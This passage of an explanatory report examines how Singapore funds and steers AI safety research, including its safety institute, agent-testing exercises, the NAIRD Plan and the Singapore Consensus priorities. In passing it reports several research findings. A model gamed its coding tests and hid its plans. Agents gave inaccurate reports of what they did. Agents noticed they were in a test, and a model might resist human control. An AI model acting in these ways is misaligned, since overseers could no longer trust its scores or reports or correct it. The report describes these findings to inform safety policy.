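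The same model also scored differently on the same tasks in the two environments. On Singapore's six tasks, agent B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's. A regulator would have trouble setting a pass mark when scores can depend this much on the test environment. Human reviewers checked only a 10% sample of the runs.

### The network and agreements with governments

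Both tests grew out of Singapore's membership of an international network of AI safety institutes. Ten members set up the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", but the members still work on how to test advanced AI.

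Singapore's cooperation with the United States is older than the institute. By late 2023 the two countries had mapped AI Verify onto the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*. The mapping shows companies how the requirements of the two frameworks correspond. In June 2024, two weeks after IMDA designated the institute, the governments said that the institute and its American counterpart were planning joint work. In July they agreed that their scientists would meet that September to choose projects on testing and safe model development, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024) describes. Both announcements were statements of intent. The United States belongs to the network but did not take part in the joint exercise on agents.

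The UK agreement is more formal. Teo and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed a Memorandum of Cooperation in London on 6 November 2024. MDDI's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) lists safety research, international standards, information sharing, and joint development of tests that cover an AI system's whole life. It also provides for rules on intellectual property, which researchers need to exchange unpublished methods. Singapore made a similar arrangement with the European Union two weeks later.

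Singapore has also worked with Japan on translating safety tests and with Canada on whether AI judges are consistent across languages. Multilingual testing is a sensible speciality for a small institute in Singapore, because the country has researchers who speak several Asian languages and English-only tests will miss failures that appear only in Tamil or Malay.

### Size, powers and access to models

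The institute's small budget matters less for this kind of work than it would for research that requires training large models. Nine participants shared the translation and marking, which made the first exercise affordable. But S$10 million a year also has to cover the centre's privacy research, company projects and training, so the institute can probably examine only a few risks in depth at a time.

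The institute's lack of legal power is a more serious limitation. The duties that IMDA and the centre describe are research, testing, policy and international cooperation, and do not include inspecting an AI company or stopping a release. IMDA has experience of enforcement from regulating telecommunications and media, but for AI models the institute has to rely on publishing good evidence and persuading companies to act on it.

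Without such powers, access to models also depends on the companies. The Korea–Singapore test used models that the developers already offered through programming interfaces. Testing of this kind can find problems that affect current users, but only after a model is released.

Recent agreements with companies have only partly changed this. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that Singapore and Microsoft agreed in June 2026 to explore ways of testing the most advanced models. On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with MDDI. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* reported that it covers technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on testing standards and incident response. However, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore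 does not get priority access to the company's unreleased models. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) also noted that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of Anthropic's major backers. The government therefore has a financial interest in a company whose models it plans to evaluate, which is a good reason to publish the results.

The government has commented on the access problem, though not specifically about the institute. A member of parliament asked about it after a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. In a written answer on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that the most advanced models help with specific purposes, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these purposes make up a small proportion of demand. It expects export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and plans to work with several providers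 so that Singapore does not depend on one.

This is a reasonable answer for a bank or a hospital, which can usually manage with a slightly older model. It is much less satisfactory for a safety institute, because people understand the risks of the newest models least. Having several suppliers helps if one withdraws, but it does not give Singapore access to a model before its public release.

### Online safety and CATOS

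NRF has put a similar amount of money into research on harmful online content. The Online Trust and Safety Research Programme began in 2023 with S$20 million from RIE2025 and runs until 2028. MDDI, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information, was to lead it. The programme's main product is the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), which A*STAR hosts. In May 2024 NRF added S$30 million, bringing the total to S$50 million over five years, according to MDDI's *Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS) to Receive S$50 Million* (2024).

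CATOS builds tools to detect deepfakes, false claims and hate speech. It also studies what makes people vulnerable to such content, and tests watermarks and other ways to show where an image or article came from. MDDI's *Online Trust and Safety Research Programme* (2024) reported that more than 30 people were involved by January 2024. At its official launch that May, CATOS had its own fact-checking technology and planned to explore tools for CheckMate, a volunteer group that checks dubious messages people forward to it on WhatsApp. It had also signed an agreement with Adobe on tracing the origin of digital content. The extra S$30 million was mainly for new detection methods, open research calls and a sandbox for testing tools against online harms.

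Teo called the two centres complementary when launching CATOS. The Digital Trust Centre studies whether a system deserves trust, while CATOS mostly studies what people do with AI and social media. A deepfake generator, for example, can work as its developer intended and still be a problem that CATOS would study. CATOS's budget therefore counts as spending on digital trust in the broad sense, but only part of it funds trustworthy AI in the sense of systems that are themselves safe and reliable.

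### After the first grant

The Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant should run out at the end of September 2027, a year and a half after RIE2025 ended. NRF evidently expects the centre to continue, since the centre has a role in the RIE2030 plan, which runs until March 2031. If NRF and IMDA renewed the grant at S$50 million and funded it entirely from the Smart Nation and Digital Economy domain, it would use about 4% of the domain's initial budget.

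## How research priorities are set, from the 2023 strategy to the S$1 billion plan

NRF administers the money for AI research, but it shares the choice of topics with the digital ministry, MDDI. A National AI Council, chaired by the prime minister, has also existed since February 2026. Outside scientists advise through the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research, although it is much less clear that their advice affects Singapore's own spending.

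### The 2023 strategy and conference

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the second National AI Strategy on 4 December 2023. Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, named three research areas in which Singapore could develop a competitive advantage:

- responsible AI, which is safe, reliable, less biased and open to audit;
- resource-efficient AI, which needs less data, computing power and energy;
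- reasoning AI, which has a better grasp of logical and physical concepts and can explain its outputs.

Trustworthy AI was therefore a research priority partly for economic reasons. Wong also argued that a rule licensing AI systems only if their makers could prove them harmless was very likely to stifle innovation. A government that rejects such a rule has to rely more on research and testing.

The speech opened the first Singapore Conference on AI. According to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), the ministry, under its earlier name, and the government's Smart Nation Group organised the conference with the Topos Institute, an American research institute. NRF was not an organiser. More than 40 experts were invited to identify the critical questions about AI and suggest how to measure progress on them, and they settled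 on twelve. MDDI hoped the questions would inspire researchers around the world but announced no funding for them.

### Budget 2024 and public computing

In the February 2024 Budget, Wong committed over S$1 billion over five years to AI computing, talent and industry development. The government also set aside S$500 million for high-performance computing. Both commitments were meant for the whole AI economy, including but not limited to research.

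NRF's clearest contribution that year was S$270 million for public supercomputing. The money helped pay for Aspire 2B, which the National Supercomputing Centre launched at NTU on 8 June 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research*). The machine has more than 1,500 Nvidia H200 chips and four times the combined computing power of the centre's previous two machines, Aspire 2A and 2A+. More than 9,000 public researchers can use it. Part of the S$270 million also paid for training 1,000 specialists to operate supercomputers.

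The centre and the government mostly talk about using Aspire 2B for climate modelling, healthcare and Asian languages, but it could be just as useful for safety research. For example, to find out whether someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), a researcher has to retrain the model and test it again. This takes a lot of computing power but doesn't require the developer's permission.

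### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. They came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. IMDA set up the forum, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

Eight academics on a planning committee prepared the first draft. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of NTU. The five writing coordinators, three researchers and two IMDA officials, drew on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's safety institute, and revised the text after several rounds of comments. Participants contributed as individuals, so the presence of OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff does not commit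 either company to anything.

The list of contributors has people from bodies that NRF funds, including AI Singapore and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, but nobody from NRF itself.

Song and colleagues divide the field into three areas. One of these, risk assessment, means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. One problem is how to test a model when neither the company nor the tester wants to share its secrets. Ideally, the tester would have no direct access to the model's parameters, which would protect the company's intellectual property. The company would also not know exactly which tests the tester was running, so it would be harder to prepare the model for them. Researchers still have to build secure systems for this and decide how much access each kind of test needs. Progress would be particularly useful to Singapore's institute, which has no legal power to demand access.

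The second area, development, covers how to specify what a system should do, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. A well-known difficulty is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Song and colleagues describe a model that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, passing tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the model to avoid planning such exploits, it learned to hide its plans.

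The third area, control, concerns monitoring a system after its creation and intervening when necessary. The second edition of the Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of monitoring an agent in real time and being able to step in while it is running. This is harder than reading the agent's final report, which may be wrong about what it did, as the Korea–Singapore tests showed.

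The Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI. It excludes policy research and work that simply makes AI more powerful. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials describe it as a research roadmap for governments and developers that want to build safety into their AI strategies. Singapore's next research plan came nine months after the meeting.

### The National AI R&D Plan

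Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, announced the updated National AI Research and Development (NAIRD) Plan on 24 January 2026. It commits over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. Teo (2026) called it "truly a collaboration between the NRF and my Ministry" in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*. The money comes from the RIE2025 and RIE2030 budgets, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research*. Adding it to the RIE totals would therefore count it twice.

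MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) sets out three parts: fundamental research, applied research and talent.

For fundamental research, the government will set up Research Centres of Excellence in universities and other public research institutions. They will work on four areas:

- responsible AI;
- resource-efficient AI;
- emerging methods, such as new ways to build models that act autonomously or handle several types of data;
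- general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

The research centres are separate from the AI Centres of Excellence that more than 70 companies have set up in Singapore, mostly to develop and use AI products. The research centres will be fewer and larger, and will work on long-term problems. The government does not appear to have awarded any of them yet, so there is no host, director or budget by which to judge the responsible AI work.

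Descriptions of that work also vary. In 2023 Wong emphasised bias, reliability and audits. The Star described systems that guard against malicious use, while Mothership (2026) mentioned safeguards against AI risks and protection of AI systems from attackers. A centre could fit any of these descriptions without studying how people might lose control of a very capable system.

Teo wants the centres to share their discoveries openly. Openness is a good default for publicly funded science, but a responsible AI centre will need exceptions. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

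The applied part of the plan supports the use of AI in areas such as manufacturing, health and urban planning. It aims to train people who know both AI and another field, and to build the engineering skills needed to turn theory into working systems. The talent part ranges from training school-age competitors for the International Olympiad to jobs for university faculty, and includes the visiting professorships. In March, NUS Computing (2026) announced six grants to its faculty under the professorship scheme. One went to He Bingsheng of NUS and Bo Li of the University of Illinois for SentinelAgent, a project on secure and responsible AI agents.

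### The National AI Council and the strategy update

The government set up the National AI Council in February 2026, chaired by Wong, who was by then prime minister. The council gives strategic direction and oversees "AI Missions" in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare. The Singapore Government said these sectors made up around 40% of the economy in 2025. The missions are meant to transform whole industries, and none of them is about safety.

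On 20 May, Teo announced MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), which lists ten priorities. The research priority is to carry out the NAIRD Plan, which MDDI says it funded "with support from the National Research Foundation". A separate priority on trust includes stronger governance and more capacity for AI testing, assurance and safety, but MDDI gave no figure for it. On paper, ministers set the direction, and NRF is the funder and partner.

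### The second Consensus

In January, Teo said the government was still assessing whether a second safety meeting was needed. The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the new Consensus followed in July. IMDA and two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, provided the secretariat. The steering committee grew to 14 members, including an IMDA official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Again, none of the people listed came from NRF.

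The main structural change was the addition of a fourth area, societal resilience, which was a subsection of control in 2025. Bengio and colleagues argue that prevention alone is insufficient, citing the growing number of incidents. Open-weight models are a large part of the reason. The group estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and developers cannot recall them after release. Resilience research includes faster ways to repair software in critical infrastructure, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

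The second addition was a companion report on AI agents, which proposes ten principles for managing their risks. "Least privilege", for example, means giving an agent only the access it needs for its job, so an agent that schedules meetings should not be able to open payroll records. "Interruptibility" means a person can stop the agent. Some of the principles are already fairly easy to apply, but keeping groups of agents stable is still a research problem.

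Bengio and colleagues also give more attention to evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, which can make a dangerous model look safe. This is a practical problem for Singapore, since some agents in the international testing exercise detected that they were in a simulation.

### Does the Consensus steer Singapore's funding?

There is little sign that the Consensus directly shapes research priorities. Wong chose responsible AI as a research priority 16 months before the first Consensus meeting. Resource-efficient AI was also on the 2023 list, so two of the four areas for the new research centres came from the earlier strategy.

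The grants follow a similar pattern. AI Singapore announced its 2025 joint call, which included a theme on the control of agents, on 15 April, eleven days before the meeting. That was too early for the theme to have come from the finished Consensus, but it could have come from the same conversations, because the organisers circulated a draft to participants and one contributor was from AI Singapore. The strategy update came out the day after the second meeting ended and about two months before the second Consensus.

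The contents overlap only in part:

| Area of the Consensus | Closest match in the NAIRD Plan |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Responsible AI, if it includes audits and testing |
| Development | Responsible AI, especially safeguards and security |
| Control | Possibly responsible AI; MDDI does not mention it by name |
| Societal resilience (from 2026) | No clear match |

The other three areas for the research centres are mainly about making AI cheaper or more capable, which the Consensus deliberately leaves out. The NAIRD Plan covers AI research in general, so a list of safety priorities could inform only part of it. But Teo's speech mentioned the Consensus as an achievement of the 2025 meeting and did not present it as the basis for the plan.

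The Consensus probably has more influence through the people who contribute to it. He Bingsheng, who leads the SentinelAgent project, contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did staff from AI Singapore and several local universities. If the government's forthcoming terms for a responsible AI centre include loss of control or evaluation awareness, that will be stronger evidence that the Consensus has shaped NRF's spending.

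### Telling the sums apart

The government has announced several sums for AI, and some of them look alike:

| Sum | Period | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Over S$500 million | 2019–2023 | Public AI research, from RIE2020 and RIE2025 |
| Over S$1 billion (Budget 2024) | Five years | Computing, talent and industry development |
| S$500 million | Set aside in 2024 | High-performance computing for AI |
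| S$270 million | Committed in 2024 | NRF's public supercomputing, including Aspire 2B and training |
| Over S$1 billion (NAIRD Plan) | 2025–2030 | Fundamental and applied AI research, and talent |

The first and last amounts are successive rounds of research funding, so they can reasonably be added, which means Singapore has committed over S$1.5 billion to public AI research since 2019. The figure of more than S$500 million that The Nation attributed to AI Singapore probably comes from the first round, so it should not be added to this total.

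The S$500 million for computing is probably part of the Budget 2024 money, since computing was one of that money's three purposes. NRF's S$270 million could be part of the same computing money or a separate commitment from the research budget. Both S$1 billion programmes pay for talent, and their periods overlap, so the same scholarship could in principle appear in both. The five rows add up to more than S$3.2 billion, which is almost certainly too high.

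### How large is the safety work?

The NAIRD Plan averages S$200 million a year, and the Digital Trust Centre's S$10 million a year is 5% of that. The comparison gives a sense of scale but does not show what share of its AI research money Singapore spends on safety.

The Digital Trust Centre's grant dates from 2022, before the NAIRD Plan's funding period, and IMDA pays part of it. Some of the grant goes to privacy and data sharing, so 5% is too high as a measure of safety work. But the figure also leaves out AI Singapore's grants, the visiting professorships and whatever the responsible AI centre receives. If half of the NAIRD money went to fundamental research and the government divided that half equally among the four areas, responsible AI would get S$25 million a year, two and a half times the Digital Trust Centre's average. A less generous split could easily leave it with less than the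 Digital Trust Centre has now.

There seems to be no official breakdown of the S$1 billion. Neither MDDI's announcement nor Teo's speech gives an amount for each of the plan's three parts or for responsible AI.

### Trust for adoption, or research on advanced risks

The government's main argument for funding this work is that people will not use AI they don't trust. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Teo made this case in September 2026 by comparing AI with civil aviation. Thousands of standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports operate, and without them neither passengers nor crew would board. Teo said AI would eventually need something similar, and that Singapore should develop safeguards as it adopts AI.

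The argument is persuasive for testing the products that hospitals and banks are buying now, because companies want to know whether a chatbot leaks data and may pay to find out. It works less well for rare but very severe failures. Customers can be satisfied with a model for years without learning whether it would resist human control in unusual circumstances, so user demand will not produce enough research on that question.

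Some people in Singapore want the country to do more about these risks. In *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026) argue that AI companies cannot police themselves, because their safety commitments conflict with their commercial incentives. They think countries could agree to pace AI development if each had a trusted way to check that the others were complying, and that Singapore is well placed to help. Plueckebaum works at the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and several contributors to the 2026 Consensus were also from the Hub.

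The government has moved some way in this direction in its diplomacy. On 22 September Wong backed a declaration by 20 national leaders and the European Commission calling for people to keep control of the most advanced AI (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026). They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Two days later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, said countries with different rules could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Lee also reported Singapore's aim to excel at turning AI into economic and social value.

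Research on verification would suit a small country better than trying to build the most powerful models. Bengio and colleagues recommend work on hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing confidential information. The responsible AI part of the NAIRD Plan is broad enough to include this work, but MDDI has not said that the plan will fund it.
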